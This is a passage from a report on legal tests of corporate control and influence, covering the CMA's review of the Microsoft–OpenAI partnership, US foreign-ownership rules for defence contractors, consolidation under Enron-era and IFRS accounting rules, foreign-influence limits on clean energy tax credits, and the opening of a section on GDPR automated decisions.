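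Some people found the outcome suspicious because of the politics of early 2025. The government wanted its regulators to encourage growth and investment, and in January it replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, on an interim basis. Macfarlanes suggested that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review of a global technology deal, but thought the facts appeared to support the decision. OpenAI's new investors and freer access to computing would have weakened the case for de facto control under any chair. But the new computing terms came in the same month as the new chair, so we can't tell from the timing of the decision which of the two mattered more.

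The CMA decided only that the partnership was not a merger it could review. It added that this finding did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership.

### Mistral, Anthropic and Inflection

The CMA also examined several smaller AI partnerships. In May 2024 it found that Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral, a French developer in which Microsoft had invested about €15 million. The CMA identified computing commitments, distribution agreements and future collaboration as possible sources of influence, and said the test was whether they made the developer dependent on its partner in a way that affected the developer's commercial policy.

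Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic through notes convertible into non-voting shares. The CMA considered whether other rights might give Google more influence than such a stake would suggest, and in November 2024 it found no material influence. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence, because Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet the other tests for jurisdiction. The law firm Clifford Chance later asked the CMA to explain how convertible notes and non-voting shares could contribute to material influence.

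The CMA did treat Microsoft's 2024 arrangement with Inflection, another AI developer, as a merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company. Microsoft had hired Inflection's core team and licensed its technology, and the CMA considered the team, its know-how and the licence together to be a business that Microsoft had acquired. It then cleared the deal on competition grounds. If most of OpenAI's staff had accepted Microsoft's job offer in November 2023, the CMA might have faced the same question on a much larger scale.

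### OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent, then worth roughly $135 billion. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent and the right to appoint and remove the directors.

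Microsoft and OpenAI made a new agreement alongside the restructuring. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology to 2032.

Microsoft thus gained a large conventional shareholding and gave up some of its power over a vital input. The 27 percent stake would matter little under the British test, because Microsoft already had material influence and a stake of that size does not by itself bring de facto control. The Foundation's right to remove directors weighs against control by Microsoft. The $250 billion commitment is harder to judge, because it ties OpenAI to Azure for years but also leaves Microsoft relying on one customer for a large amount of revenue.

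### Plans to amend the test

A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* calls the British tests for jurisdiction "notoriously expansive". In January 2026 the government proposed to narrow the discretion they give the CMA. Under the plan in Department for Business and Trade's *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026), the CMA could consider only a closed list of factors when it assesses material influence or de facto control:

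- shares or votes above a threshold, for example 15 percent, or a smaller holding combined with other factors
- rights to appoint directors or have representatives on the board
- special voting rights or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

The government said that the CMA already considered these factors in practice, and that listing them would make its jurisdiction easier to predict. Davis Polk replied that the factors were still broad enough to cover most deals, and gave consultancy arrangements as an example. That seems right, because all three of the CMA's headings in the OpenAI case would fit the list, and the list doesn't specify how much of the permitted evidence is enough to establish material influence.

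However, the closed list might exclude the conduct that prompted the OpenAI investigation. In November 2023, Microsoft put pressure on OpenAI's board by hiring the dismissed chief executive and offering jobs to his colleagues. No item on the list clearly covers this, unless a public job offer counts as a commercial arrangement. Ministers could amend the list, but they would probably do so only after a case had exposed the omission.

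The plan would also replace the independent panels that decide in-depth merger cases with committees of the CMA's board. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* warned that this could expose decisions to government pressure and make them less predictable in the long run. In its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, the CMA supported the vast majority of the proposals.

The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in May 2026. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* says this confirmed the general intention to go ahead, although ministers had not yet published a formal response to the consultation. HSF Kramer's *King's Speech* says the bill will make it clearer which mergers the CMA is likely to review. Keir Starmer's government has since left office, and at the end of October the Department for Business and Trade was still analysing the consultation responses.

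## Foreign influence over US defence contractors

An American company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot get clearance to handle classified information until the government is satisfied that this does not put the information at risk. The foreign owner may be able to keep its stake by giving up particular powers over the company, and an owner with more influence must give up more.

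Foreign influence can put a company's facility clearance at stake, and the company needs that clearance before it can work on a classified contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles these clearances for the Department of Defense and many other agencies. CFIUS may review the foreign investment at the same time, in a separate process.

### Power that could expose secrets

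Under 32 CFR 117.11, a company is subject to foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign party has the power to decide how it is managed or run in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. The power counts even if the foreign party has never used it, and it can come from shares, contracts or other means, including the ability to influence the choice of a single director.

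The definition requires both power and potential harm, so a foreign party that could dictate only a company's advertising would probably not meet it. The definition sets no minimum shareholding.

The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* (2026) quotes DCSA's own definition, which covers power "whether or not exercised, and whether or not exercisable". Taken literally, that would include powers nobody could use. The fuller wording of a rule the department proposed in 2026 suggests DCSA means that power counts whether or not it comes from owning shares.

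A company applying for its first clearance must wait until protective measures are in place. One that already has a clearance can keep it while negotiating those measures in good faith, as long as nothing indicates that classified information is at risk. If the company can't or won't agree to acceptable measures, it loses the clearance.

### Nine questions about foreign interests

DCSA learns about foreign interests largely from what companies report about themselves on Standard Form 328 (SF 328), the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). According to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, a February 2026 revision kept the form's nine questions and main thresholds. The last column of the table gives the likely purpose of each question.

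| Question | What the company must disclose | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign holdings of 5 percent or more of any class of shares or of the capital | Voting power, including votes held through intermediaries |
| 2 | Its own stakes of 10 percent or more in foreign businesses | Assets and operations abroad that someone could use as leverage |
| 3 | Foreign directors and managers | A direct say in decisions |
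| 4 | Foreign power over appointments or over any of its decisions, used or not | Control through contracts or informal means |
| 5 | Any contracts, agreements or understandings with foreign persons | Dependence on suppliers, and shared technology |
| 6 | Any debts or other obligations to foreign persons | A lender's leverage |
| 7 | 5 percent or more of revenue or net income from one foreign source, or 15 percent from all of them | A customer's leverage |
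| 8 | Managers who also work for or advise foreign persons | Divided loyalties |
| 9 | Any other sign that a foreign person could influence the company and so gain access to government information or harm government contracts | Routes that the other questions miss |

A "foreign person" includes any business that a foreign person controls, so a loan from the American subsidiary of a foreign bank counts as foreign debt. If nominee holdings (shares registered in the name of a broker or other intermediary) make up 5 percent or more of a class of voting shares, the company must identify the large foreign institutional investors behind them. It must also report whether any investor has tried to influence management appointments or strategy, even unsuccessfully.

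A foreign customer that provides a small share of a contractor's revenue can still require a yes answer to Question 7 if it provides a larger share of net income. Suppose a contractor has revenue of $40 million and net income of $2 million. A foreign customer that pays it $1.2 million provides only 3 percent of revenue, but if that work earns $150,000 of the net income, the customer's share is 7.5 percent and the contractor must answer yes. *Wiley Updates DCSA and FOCI Handbook for 2025*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the 2025 form lowered the threshold for total foreign revenue to 15 percent.

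Questions 5 and 6 have no threshold. A company with many small foreign contracts unrelated to defence can summarise them by country, but it must name every foreign supplier whose products or services it uses in government work. The instructions specifically mention software and code. A cheap but essential foreign program therefore appears on the form, even though it would fall below the Federal Reserve's limits on business relationships.

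For question 8, each manager with a foreign position must state what share of their time the position takes and how often they visit the foreign organisation. This requirement was new in 2025, as Friedman, McAllister and colleagues reported in *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025).

The thresholds are easier to defend than the Federal Reserve's because crossing one leads only to disclosure and review. DCSA then judges whether the company is under FOCI and how much risk that creates. The instructions define influence broadly, as overt or covert efforts that affect things like decisions, perceptions, and the accuracy and completeness of information.

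Suppose the supplier with 3 percent of its customer's shares is foreign and the customer is a cleared contractor. The holding is too small for question 1, but the contractor must disclose the supply contract under question 5. Questions 4 and 9 are harder. The contractor's own managers must answer them, and although they call the supplier before every big decision, they might honestly regard this as prudence rather than as a power the supplier holds.

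Companies must report any material change by updating the form. They must also tell DCSA in writing when they begin talks that could reasonably lead to foreign ownership or control. The regulation itself does not set a deadline in days for these reports. Knowingly making a false statement on the form is a crime.

### What DCSA weighs

The regulation lists eight factors for DCSA to consider together:

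- the record of espionage against American targets
- enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without permission
- its record of complying with American laws and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information it would handle
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign influence, including whether the stake is a majority or a minority
- security agreements between the United States and the foreign country
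- any ownership or control by a foreign government
- anything else that indicates a foreign ability to control or influence the company

The Congressional Research Service notes that the regulation doesn't explain which factors matter most. A more basic problem for measuring influence is that only some of the factors concern it. Two investors with identical shares and rights could be treated differently because one comes from a close ally and the other from a country with a record of spying. CFIUS judges an investor's power and the danger of a deal separately, whereas DCSA considers both kinds of evidence together. DCSA's approach is sensible for protecting secrets, but little can be inferred from a finding of FOCI alone about how much influence the foreign party has.

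### Remedies from a board resolution to a voting trust

If foreign influence comes from something other than ownership, DCSA looks for a way to weaken that tie. For example, a company might repay a foreign loan, find more American customers, or physically separate the unit that does classified work.

For foreign ownership, the regulation provides a series of increasingly strict arrangements:

| Foreign party's position | Remedy | What it can keep | What it gives up |
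|---|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | Its shares and votes | Access to classified information |
| A right to board representation, but no effective control | Security control agreement | Its votes and representation | Access to classified information, and a board without a government-cleared outsider |
| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | Representation and a direct voice in the business | A majority on the board and access to classified information |
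| Effective ownership or control | Proxy agreement | Legal title, the financial benefits and certain vetoes | Its votes and its role in management |
| Effective ownership or control | Voting trust | The financial benefits and certain vetoes | Legal title, its votes and its role in management |

Suppose a foreign electronics group buys 6 percent of the shares in a radar manufacturer with seven directors, without gaining the right to a board seat. The manufacturer answers yes to question 1, and its board passes a resolution that identifies the group and certifies that the group will have no access to classified information. The board must confirm every year that the resolution is still effective.

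The group then raises its stake to 20 percent and gains the right to name one director. A security control agreement may now be enough. Under it, the group gets its seat, but the board must also include at least one outside director, an American with a security clearance and no previous ties to either company. The manufacturer can still work on contracts at any classification level for which it is cleared.

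At 60 percent, the group effectively controls the manufacturer. Under a special security agreement, it can still appoint representatives to the board and argue for its plans, but they cannot be a majority of the directors, even though the group holds a majority of the votes. The manufacturer may also need a government decision called a national interest determination before it can access top secret and certain other highly sensitive information.

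If the group wants the manufacturer to compete for top secret work without that restriction, it can accept a proxy agreement. Cleared American citizens approved by the government then vote the group's shares and join the board. The group can no longer use its 60 percent stake to choose or dismiss directors, and the power to dismiss them is normally what makes a board accommodate a majority shareholder. A voting trust works similarly, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares. Both arrangements give the company more access to classified information than a special security agreement does, but leave the owner with less influence.

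Even then, the owner may keep a right to approve mergers, dissolution, bankruptcy, mortgages on the company's assets, and the sale of a substantial part of them. CFIUS does not include a merger veto among the minority protections it considers harmless, so it could treat an owner as a controller while DCSA considers the same owner safely insulated. These positions are compatible because a merger veto protects the owner's money without letting it see classified files.

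These formal changes would do little if the owner's staff could still email the company's engineers freely. Companies under any of the four agreements must therefore have a board security committee and plans to control visitors, technology and electronic communications. They generally can't share an address with the foreign parent. DCSA meets with each committee at least once a year, and the committee's chair must report any breaches.

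### What companies failed to report

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 27 case files for *Industrial Security* (2005) and interviewed staff at DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, and at selected contractors. One contractor had waited 21 months to report foreign influence after giving a subcontract to a foreign company. Another had hired a foreign citizen as its president, which the Defense Security Service discovered nine months later on the contractor's website. A third had had a foreign citizen on its board for 15 months before GAO noticed.

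GAO also found a foreign-owned contractor that appeared to have kept its access to classified information for at least six months without any protective measure. The manual then in force required the agency to suspend a clearance in such cases. Some field offices did this, but others rarely suspended a clearance if the contractor was cooperating.

There are too few files here to show how often companies report late. The agency didn't know either, because it didn't compile the dates of foreign transactions or know how many contractors were operating under protective measures. Two of the three omissions were found by chance, which suggests there were others that nobody found.

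The Department of Defense rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and partly accepted the other. It argued that its process was adequate and that collecting this information wouldn't help protect secrets. GAO replied that the department had offered no evidence for this and was relying on "blind faith". GAO did not show that any of the late reports had led to a leak, but its argument was stronger, because an agency that doesn't know when foreign influence began can't tell how long its secrets were exposed.

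Inspections can partly make up for poor reporting, but DCSA has had too few people to do them. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) says the agency reported in 2023 that it had the resources to oversee only about 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry. It completed about a third of its required security reviews that year. DCSA listed as a key risk the facilities under FOCI that had gone more than 18 months without a review. Reviews rose from 3,618 in fiscal year 2023 to 4,634 in 2025. This time the department accepted all of GAO's recommendations, including one for a plan to deal with the staff shortage.

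In a report covered by Inside Defense, the department's inspector general found that policies on national interest determinations set out the requirements clearly but did not properly define who was responsible for what.

### The extension to unclassified contracts

Foreign influence can also do damage when no classified information is involved. GAO's *Defense Procurement* describes a foreign manufacturer that fraudulently obtained military contracts, illegally exported sensitive data and supplied defective parts that led to the grounding of at least 47 fighter aircraft.

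In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the Department of Defense to extend its checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to many companies without security clearances. The department set out its internal procedures in May 2024, according to Latham & Watkins' *DOD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures for Most Awards*. The department published the proposed contracting rule on May 7, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

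The rule would cover contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. Bidders would have to submit SF 328 and identify their beneficial owners, the people or companies that actually control the shares. A bidder that refused to address any risk the department considered manageable could not win a contract. Winning bidders would have 90 days after the award to put measures against these risks in place. Commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior official decided that a contract threatened national security or sensitive data.

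For companies without clearances, the proposed definition goes further than the existing one. It would cover a foreign interest that can "control or influence the business or management" of a contractor in a way that could harm its performance. Influence could therefore be enough, even without the power to make decisions.

The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies. It took the average number of companies that won such contracts each year, 3,774, and assumed two bidders for each and five subcontractors for each bidder. The estimate is very rough because it leaves out the bidders themselves and may count some subcontractors several times. It is about three times the number of facilities that DCSA already oversees.

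Lawyers and trade groups warned that the rule could delay purchases and that the commercial exemption was unclear, Law360 reported in *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. The concern about delay has some basis. Contracting officers could not award a contract until DCSA's system showed the company as eligible, and industry representatives told GAO that the system was often unavailable and that approval of an ownership update could take a year. DCSA is building a replacement but does not expect to finish it until fiscal year 2028.

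The comment period for the proposed rule closed on July 6, 2026, and Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) expected a final rule later in the year. The proposed rule would give a contractor three business days to report the details of a change that might put it under FOCI. This would supply the kind of deadline that GAO found missing in 2005, but the three days would start only when the contractor decided that the change might matter or heard about it from a subcontractor.

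## Control through contracts alone in accounting and tax rules

Companies publish consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company's assets, debts and profits with those of every business it controls. If control required a majority of the votes, a company could hide its debts in a business whose votes belonged to someone else. Accounting rules therefore include tests under which a company can control a business without owning any of its shares. The Federal Reserve presumes control when one company consolidates another. In 2025 Congress added a different test of this kind to the clean energy tax credits, mainly to catch Chinese influence that works through contracts.

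### Enron and the variable interest entity

Enron, an American energy company, kept large debts out of its accounts through special purpose entities, businesses that exist to hold particular assets or debts. Enron and a Californian public pension fund each owned half of an investment partnership called JEDI. Because they shared control, Enron didn't have to consolidate JEDI. In 1997 the pension fund sold its half for $383 million to Chewco, a new entity that an Enron employee managed. Chewco borrowed nearly all the money, and Enron guaranteed much of that debt.

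Under the accounting practice of the time, Enron could still leave both entities out of its accounts if independent investors controlled Chewco and had put in equity of at least 3 percent of its assets, or about $11.5 million. On paper Chewco met both conditions, but JEDI had supplied $6.6 million in cash as security for the equity, so outsiders had only about $4.9 million at risk, or 1.3 percent of Chewco's assets. In November 2001 Enron admitted that Chewco had never qualified and put both entities back into its accounts from 1997 onwards, which added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000. Enron went bankrupt the following month.

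The arrangement failed the rule because $6.6 million was missing, but the rule was weak anyway, because an investor who puts up 3 percent of a business's money is unlikely to be running it.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, responded in 2003 with rules on variable interest entities. These are businesses whose owners have put in too little equity for them to operate without further support, or whose owners lack the usual powers and risks of ownership. The rules presume that equity below 10 percent of assets is too little. At first, a company had to consolidate such an entity if the company would bear most of its expected losses. If nobody would, the company that would receive most of the expected gains had to consolidate it. Banks could avoid consolidating an entity and still manage it by selling part of the expected losses to an outside investor.

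The Board changed the test in 2009. Under the current rules, known as ASC 810, a company consolidates a variable interest entity if it meets two conditions:

- It has the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the entity's economic performance.
- It must absorb losses, or has the right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

Chinese internet companies are the best-known users of these rules. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of their businesses, so Chinese citizens, often the founders, hold the shares of the company that operates in China. Through a Chinese subsidiary, a company listed in New York signs contracts that let it vote those shares, buy them when the law allows, and collect the profits as service fees. The listed company owns none of the operating company's shares but reports all of that company's revenue. Investors bear the risk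 that Chinese courts might refuse to enforce the contracts on which the arrangement depends.

### Power under the international standard

Companies in most other large economies use international standards. The IASB's *Basis for Conclusions* explains that companies had applied the earlier international rules inconsistently, for example when an investor had control without a majority of the votes. The replacement is the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), usually called IFRS 10. Under it, an investor controls a business only if all of the following are true:

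- The investor has power over the business.
- Its own returns vary with how the business performs.
- It can use its power to affect those returns.

An investor has power if its existing rights let it direct the activities that significantly affect the business's returns. It doesn't need to have used those rights or to own any shares. The committee that interprets the standard confirmed in 2014 that "an investment is not needed" for control.

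In one of the IFRS Foundation's examples, an entity's only assets are sums that customers owe. Collecting the payments is routine, and the only decision that matters much is what to do when a customer defaults. Whoever manages defaults therefore has power over the entity, even if no customer has defaulted yet. A party may do most of the work and still have no power if that work involves no important decisions.

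Whether a contract to buy shares gives an investor power also depends on timing. Suppose an investor has a contract to buy most of a company's shares in 25 days, and the current shareholders can change the company's policies only at a meeting that requires 30 days' notice. The investor already has power, because nobody else can change the policies before the purchase goes through. If the purchase is six months away, the current shareholders still have power.

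Contracts can also establish control when a shareholding alone would not be enough. In another example, an investor has 40 percent of the votes and twelve others have 5 percent each. The size of the stake doesn't settle whether the investor has control, but its contractual right to appoint and dismiss the managers and set their pay is sufficient.

IFRS 10 treats many vetoes as "protective rights", which neither give an investor power nor stop someone else from having it. Its examples include a minority investor's right to approve unusually large capital spending or the issue of new shares. Georgetown's veto over share issues at Basho looks like such a right, although it became a way to control the company once Basho was running out of money. The standard partly allows for this, because an investor must reconsider whether it has control when the facts change. The interpretations committee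 has said that this applies to a lender whose rights become usable because the borrower broke the terms of a loan.

When rights alone don't settle whether an investor has power over a business, the standard lists two kinds of evidence. The stronger kind is what the investor can do in practice without a contractual right, such as choosing the key managers or making the business enter significant transactions for the investor's benefit. The weaker kind includes the business's dependence on the investor for funding, technology, supplies or specialised staff, which is never enough on its own to establish power.

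The supplier with 3 percent of its customer's shares would probably not have control, because under IFRS 10 power "arises from rights" and the supplier has hardly any. The customer does depend on the supplier, and its managers' habit of dropping plans the supplier dislikes comes fairly close to the stronger clues.

Only one investor can control a business under this standard, because otherwise two parent companies would both report the same assets and debts as their own. If two investors direct different activities, the one directing the activities that most affect returns has power. If they must act together, neither has control. CFIUS, however, can find that several parties control the same company, because each might threaten national security.

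### When a decision-maker is only an agent

Under IFRS 10, a fund manager may choose every investment a fund makes and still not control the fund. A manager that mainly acts on behalf of others is an agent, and an agent's power belongs to the people it acts for. Accountants decide whether a manager is an agent by looking at how much discretion it has, what rights others hold, how it is paid and how much of its own money is at stake.

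If a single party can dismiss the manager without giving a reason, and could do so in practice, the manager is an agent. Otherwise, accountants weigh all the factors together. A manager can't be an agent unless its pay is reasonable for the work and its terms are customary.

The standard applies these principles to several invented funds:

| Manager's stake | Who can dismiss the manager | Does the manager control the fund? |
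|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, with a narrow investment mandate | Nobody | No |
| 2 percent | A majority of the other investors, but only for breach of contract | No |
| 20 percent | A majority of the other investors, but only for breach of contract | It might |
| 20 percent | An independent board that reappoints the manager each year | No |
| 35 percent of the equity, which takes the first losses | A majority of many scattered investors, for any reason | Yes |

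The first fund's manager earns 1 percent of the fund's value. The next three managers have wide discretion and earn 1 percent of assets, plus 20 percent of profits if the fund reaches a target. The last manager earns 1 percent plus 10 percent of profits above a set level.

A larger stake increases a manager's losses in a bad year relative to its fee. If a $100 million fund loses $10 million before fees, a manager with 2 percent loses $200,000 on its stake but still collects a fee of about $1 million. A manager with 20 percent loses $2 million, about twice its fee. The second manager has much more reason to run the fund for its own benefit, so it looks less like an agent.

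The 20 percent figure is only an illustration. Under the standard, the manager "might" consider such a stake sufficient, and the level could change if the pay or other facts were different.

The two cases with a 20 percent stake have different outcomes because the removal rights differ. Investors who can dismiss a manager only for breach of contract can't dismiss it for bad judgement, so their right is merely protective. An independent board that can decline to renew the contract can replace the manager for any reason. The example also assumes that other firms could do the job. If none could, the board's right might not count, because under IFRS 10 a right counts only if its holder has the practical ability to use it. The standard lists a lack of replacement managers and a lack of necessary information among the possible obstacles.

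The last row shows another reason to give a removal right little weight. The investors can dismiss the manager whenever they like, but they are numerous and scattered. The manager's stake is also riskier than its size suggests. Suppose the entity buys $100 million of securities with $10 million of equity and $90 million of debt. The manager's 35 percent of the equity is $3.5 million, only 3.5 percent of the total funding. If the securities lose $4 million, the equity holders bear the entire loss. The manager's share is $1.4 million, or 40 percent of its investment.

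### Significant influence and the 20 percent presumption

International accounting also recognises a level of power below control. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 28 Investments in Associates and Joint Ventures* (2026) defines significant influence as the power to participate in a business's financial and operating policy decisions without controlling them. An investor with 20 percent or more of the votes is presumed to have significant influence, and one with less is presumed not to, unless the influence can be clearly demonstrated.

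The IFRS Foundation lists five usual kinds of evidence:

- a seat on the board
- participation in policy-making, including decisions about dividends
- material transactions between the investor and the business
- an exchange of managers
- the provision of essential technical information

The last item covers technical information that usually passes from the investor to the company, the reverse of the flow that concerns CFIUS. A business may have to defer to whoever supplies the know-how it depends on. IAS 28 doesn't specify how much information is essential, so the item can justify a closer look but can't measure influence.

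The supplier has a better chance of meeting this test than the test for control. Its stake is far below 20 percent, but the managers consult it on products and possible buyers, which looks like participation in policy-making. This would be hard to demonstrate clearly when no document records the arrangement.

An investor found to have significant influence generally reports only its share of the business's profit. If it owned 25 percent of a company that earned $10 million, it would report $2.5 million. An adviser with no shares would have no share of the profit to report, however much the managers relied on its advice.

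### Power without a financial stake

Accounting tests for control require both power and exposure to the results, so they miss anyone who has power but nothing to gain or lose. One example is the proxy holders at a foreign-owned defence contractor, who choose the directors while the profits go to the owner. Another is the liquidator of a failed company. When the liquidator directs the business, a majority shareholder loses power over it, but the liquidator doesn't consolidate the company into its own accounts.

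This is sensible for accounting, because consolidated accounts are supposed to show investors which assets, debts and profits they are exposed to through a company. Adding a business whose results can't affect the company would mislead them.

The fund examples show why the same requirement is a problem for anyone who wants to know who makes the decisions. The managers with 2 percent and 20 percent stakes have the same discretion, fee terms and protection against dismissal, and they could choose identical investments for years. Yet only the manager with the 20 percent stake might control its fund, because it has more money at stake. A measure of decision-making power should give both managers the same result.

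Exposure is still useful evidence of power, because a party with a lot of money at stake has a reason to seek power and use it. A lack of exposure is weak evidence that a party lacks power. It may even be concerning, since a decision-maker with no stake doesn't share the losses from its mistakes.

IFRS 10 narrows the gap by defining returns broadly to include fees, tax benefits, savings from combining operations, and even fixed interest, which counts because the borrower might default. Most companies with power over another business will therefore have some exposure to its returns. The American rules are narrower and often don't count a manager's fee at market rates as exposure.

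An AI system has no returns of its own, so if one made a fund's investment decisions, accountants would have to look for control in the firm that supplied it, the firm that used it or the fund's investors. They could correctly determine whose accounts should include the fund without establishing how much the system had decided.

### Foreign influence in the energy tax credits

The United States subsidises clean power plants and the factories that make their components through tax credits. A law of July 4, 2025, commonly called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, denies many of these credits to companies with close ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A company can lose the credits even if the foreign party does not share in its profits.

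The law starts with "specified foreign entities". These include the governments and companies of the four countries, companies they own more than half of, and companies on certain American blacklists. An American company becomes a "foreign-influenced entity" if any of the following holds:

- One specified foreign entity owns at least 25 percent of it.
- Several of them together own at least 40 percent.
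- At least 15 percent of its debt was issued to them.
- One of them has direct authority to appoint a director or senior executive.

If five unrelated Chinese investors each own 8 percent of an American battery maker, their combined 40 percent makes it foreign-influenced, even if they have never spoken to each other. CFIUS would count them together only if they arranged to act together. The debt threshold is also low for a test of influence. A company with $200 million of debt crosses it if Chinese banks lent $30 million of that, although the lenders of the other $170 million would usually have more influence.

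Tax Equity News explains that borrowers now ask lenders to confirm that they are not specified foreign entities and promise not to become one.

A company also counts as foreign-influenced if, in the previous year, it made a payment under a contract that gives a specified foreign entity "effective control" over its power plant, its energy storage or the production of its components. U.S. Congress (2025) left this test out of the nuclear power credit and delayed that credit's bar on foreign-influenced companies for two years.

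### Contract rights that count as effective control

The statute lists the rights that count as effective control. Under any kind of contract, they include an unrestricted right to:

- decide the quantity or timing of production
- decide who may buy or use the output
- restrict access to critical data, or to the site, to the foreign party's own staff
- be the only one to operate, maintain or repair necessary equipment

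Licences for intellectual property, such as a patented way of making solar cells, face stricter conditions. A licence gives effective control if any of these is true:

- The foreign party can choose the sources of components or minerals.
- It can direct how the plant or factory operates.
- It can limit how the company uses the licensed technology.
- It can collect royalties after the tenth year.
- It can require the company to buy services for more than two years.
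- The licence leaves out know-how that the company needs to make the product without further help.
- The parties signed or modified the licence on or after July 4, 2025.

projectfinance.law's *New FEOC Guidance* counts 13 clauses in all, because the statute lists some of the rights separately for factories and power plants. ("FEOC" stands for foreign entity of concern, an older term for the same kind of company.)

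Several of these items describe dependence directly, whereas the Federal Reserve measures it by cost. Others, such as control over access to data and exclusive rights to operate equipment, let someone run a business without a vote or a board seat.

But the list covers only contractual rights, and the company must have paid the foreign party. A supplier that gave its technology away would apparently avoid the contract test, however dependent its customer became. If the supplier with 3 percent of its customer's shares were Chinese and the customer made solar panels, that supplier would apparently avoid the test too, as long as its contract contained none of the listed rights. The managers' phone calls would not count, because they are a habit and not a contractual right.

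### The Treasury's guidance and the objections to it

The Treasury and the IRS issued Notice 2026-15 on February 12, 2026. It mainly concerns "material assistance", a separate limit on how much of a project's equipment can come from prohibited foreign companies (IRS, 2026). Baker Botts' *Treasury and IRS Provide Guidance Regarding Energy Tax Credit Limits* calls effective control the hardest part of the definitions to interpret, and says the notice contains only one sentence on the definitions.

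That guidance settled whether the item about the date of the licence stands alone or only qualifies the other six. A&O Shearman's *IRS publishes guidance for the purposes of determining material assistance* explains that the Treasury treats it as standing alone, and White & Case's *Notice 2026-15* likewise says that each item needs a separate evaluation. According to Bracewell (2026), the Treasury plans regulations under which a foreign entity has effective control whenever a company pays it under a licence entered into or modified on or after July 4, 2025.

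This reading follows the words of the statute, but it has little to do with control. A licence signed on July 3, 2025, with none of the other listed terms passes the test, but an identical one signed a day later fails. The other six items therefore don't matter for new licences. The date rule is better understood as a ban on subsidising new deals for Chinese technology.

It may also catch companies that try to comply. projectfinance.law reports that most developers and manufacturers have been removing the forbidden clauses from their contracts with specified foreign entities. A company that removes one from an old licence has modified the licence after the deadline. The New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report No. 1527* (2026) asks the Treasury whether such modifications are allowed. It would be odd to treat a company as newly controlled because its licensor gave up a power over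 it.

That request is one of 31 from the bar association's tax lawyers. They also want definitions of "unrestricted", "contractual right" and "data", and want to know when an ordinary shareholder's votes amount to "direct authority" to appoint an officer. The definition of "unrestricted" could matter a great deal, because if a right to set production levels stops counting once the contract imposes a minor condition on it, foreign parties could accept such conditions and keep most of their power.

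Public companies also object to the debt threshold on more practical grounds, because they may not know who buys their bonds. Cleary Gottlieb's *New U.S. Tax Guidance on Prohibited Foreign Entity Rules for Tax Credits* says many were asking whether a worldwide bond offering could accidentally make them foreign-influenced. The notice did not address this. While the bill was in the Senate, *The Senate's Foreign Entities of Concern Provisions Are a Major Concern*, from the think tank Third Way, raised a similar problem. It objected that companies would need legal and financial information from businesses several steps away, and that those businesses might be unable to share it. EY's *New law finalizes definition of foreign entities of concern* (2025) noted that the restrictions could reach the whole renewable energy supply chain.

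These complaints come mostly from companies that want the credits and from their advisers, but the uncertainty is real. A company generally tests its status on the last day of its tax year, and can then lose a credit it relied on when investing. The timing also makes evasion possible, since a foreign party could give up a right in December and take it back in January. The notice announces a future rule against such temporary lapses.

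T1 Energy, a Texas solar panel maker, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to apply the test. T1 bought its factory from Trina Solar, a large Chinese manufacturer. PV Tech's *T1 Energy completes first tax credit sale, valued at US$160 million* reported that T1 had made deals with Trina and others to comply with the foreign-entity rules. After the February notice, T1 Energy (2026), in *Treasury Guidance Supports T1's Tax Credit Eligibility*, said the guidance was consistent with its own analysis. Catenacci (2026) was more sceptical in *Texas Solar Company Seeks Valuable US Green Energy Tax Credits*, published by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. He reported that Trina remained a principal shareholder, provided manufacturing and training support, and earned a commission on T1's sales. Experts thought such ties could disqualify T1, he wrote.

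Both accounts could be accurate. A principal shareholder may own less than 25 percent, and neither training nor a sales commission is on the statute's list of rights. Together, the shareholding, training and commission might still give Trina considerable influence over how T1 runs its factory. The law also covers arrangements "similar" to the listed ones if they give the foreign party specific authority over key aspects of production. Whether Trina has that authority depends mostly on the terms of its contracts with T1.

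## Laws that ask how much an AI system decides

Several laws already depend on how much weight an automated system has in a decision. They concern single decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a loan or a job, and none of them measures control of a whole organisation. But they address whether a person with the formal power to decide does more than approve a machine's suggestions, which the tests for investors mostly do not.

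The best-known of these laws is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed.

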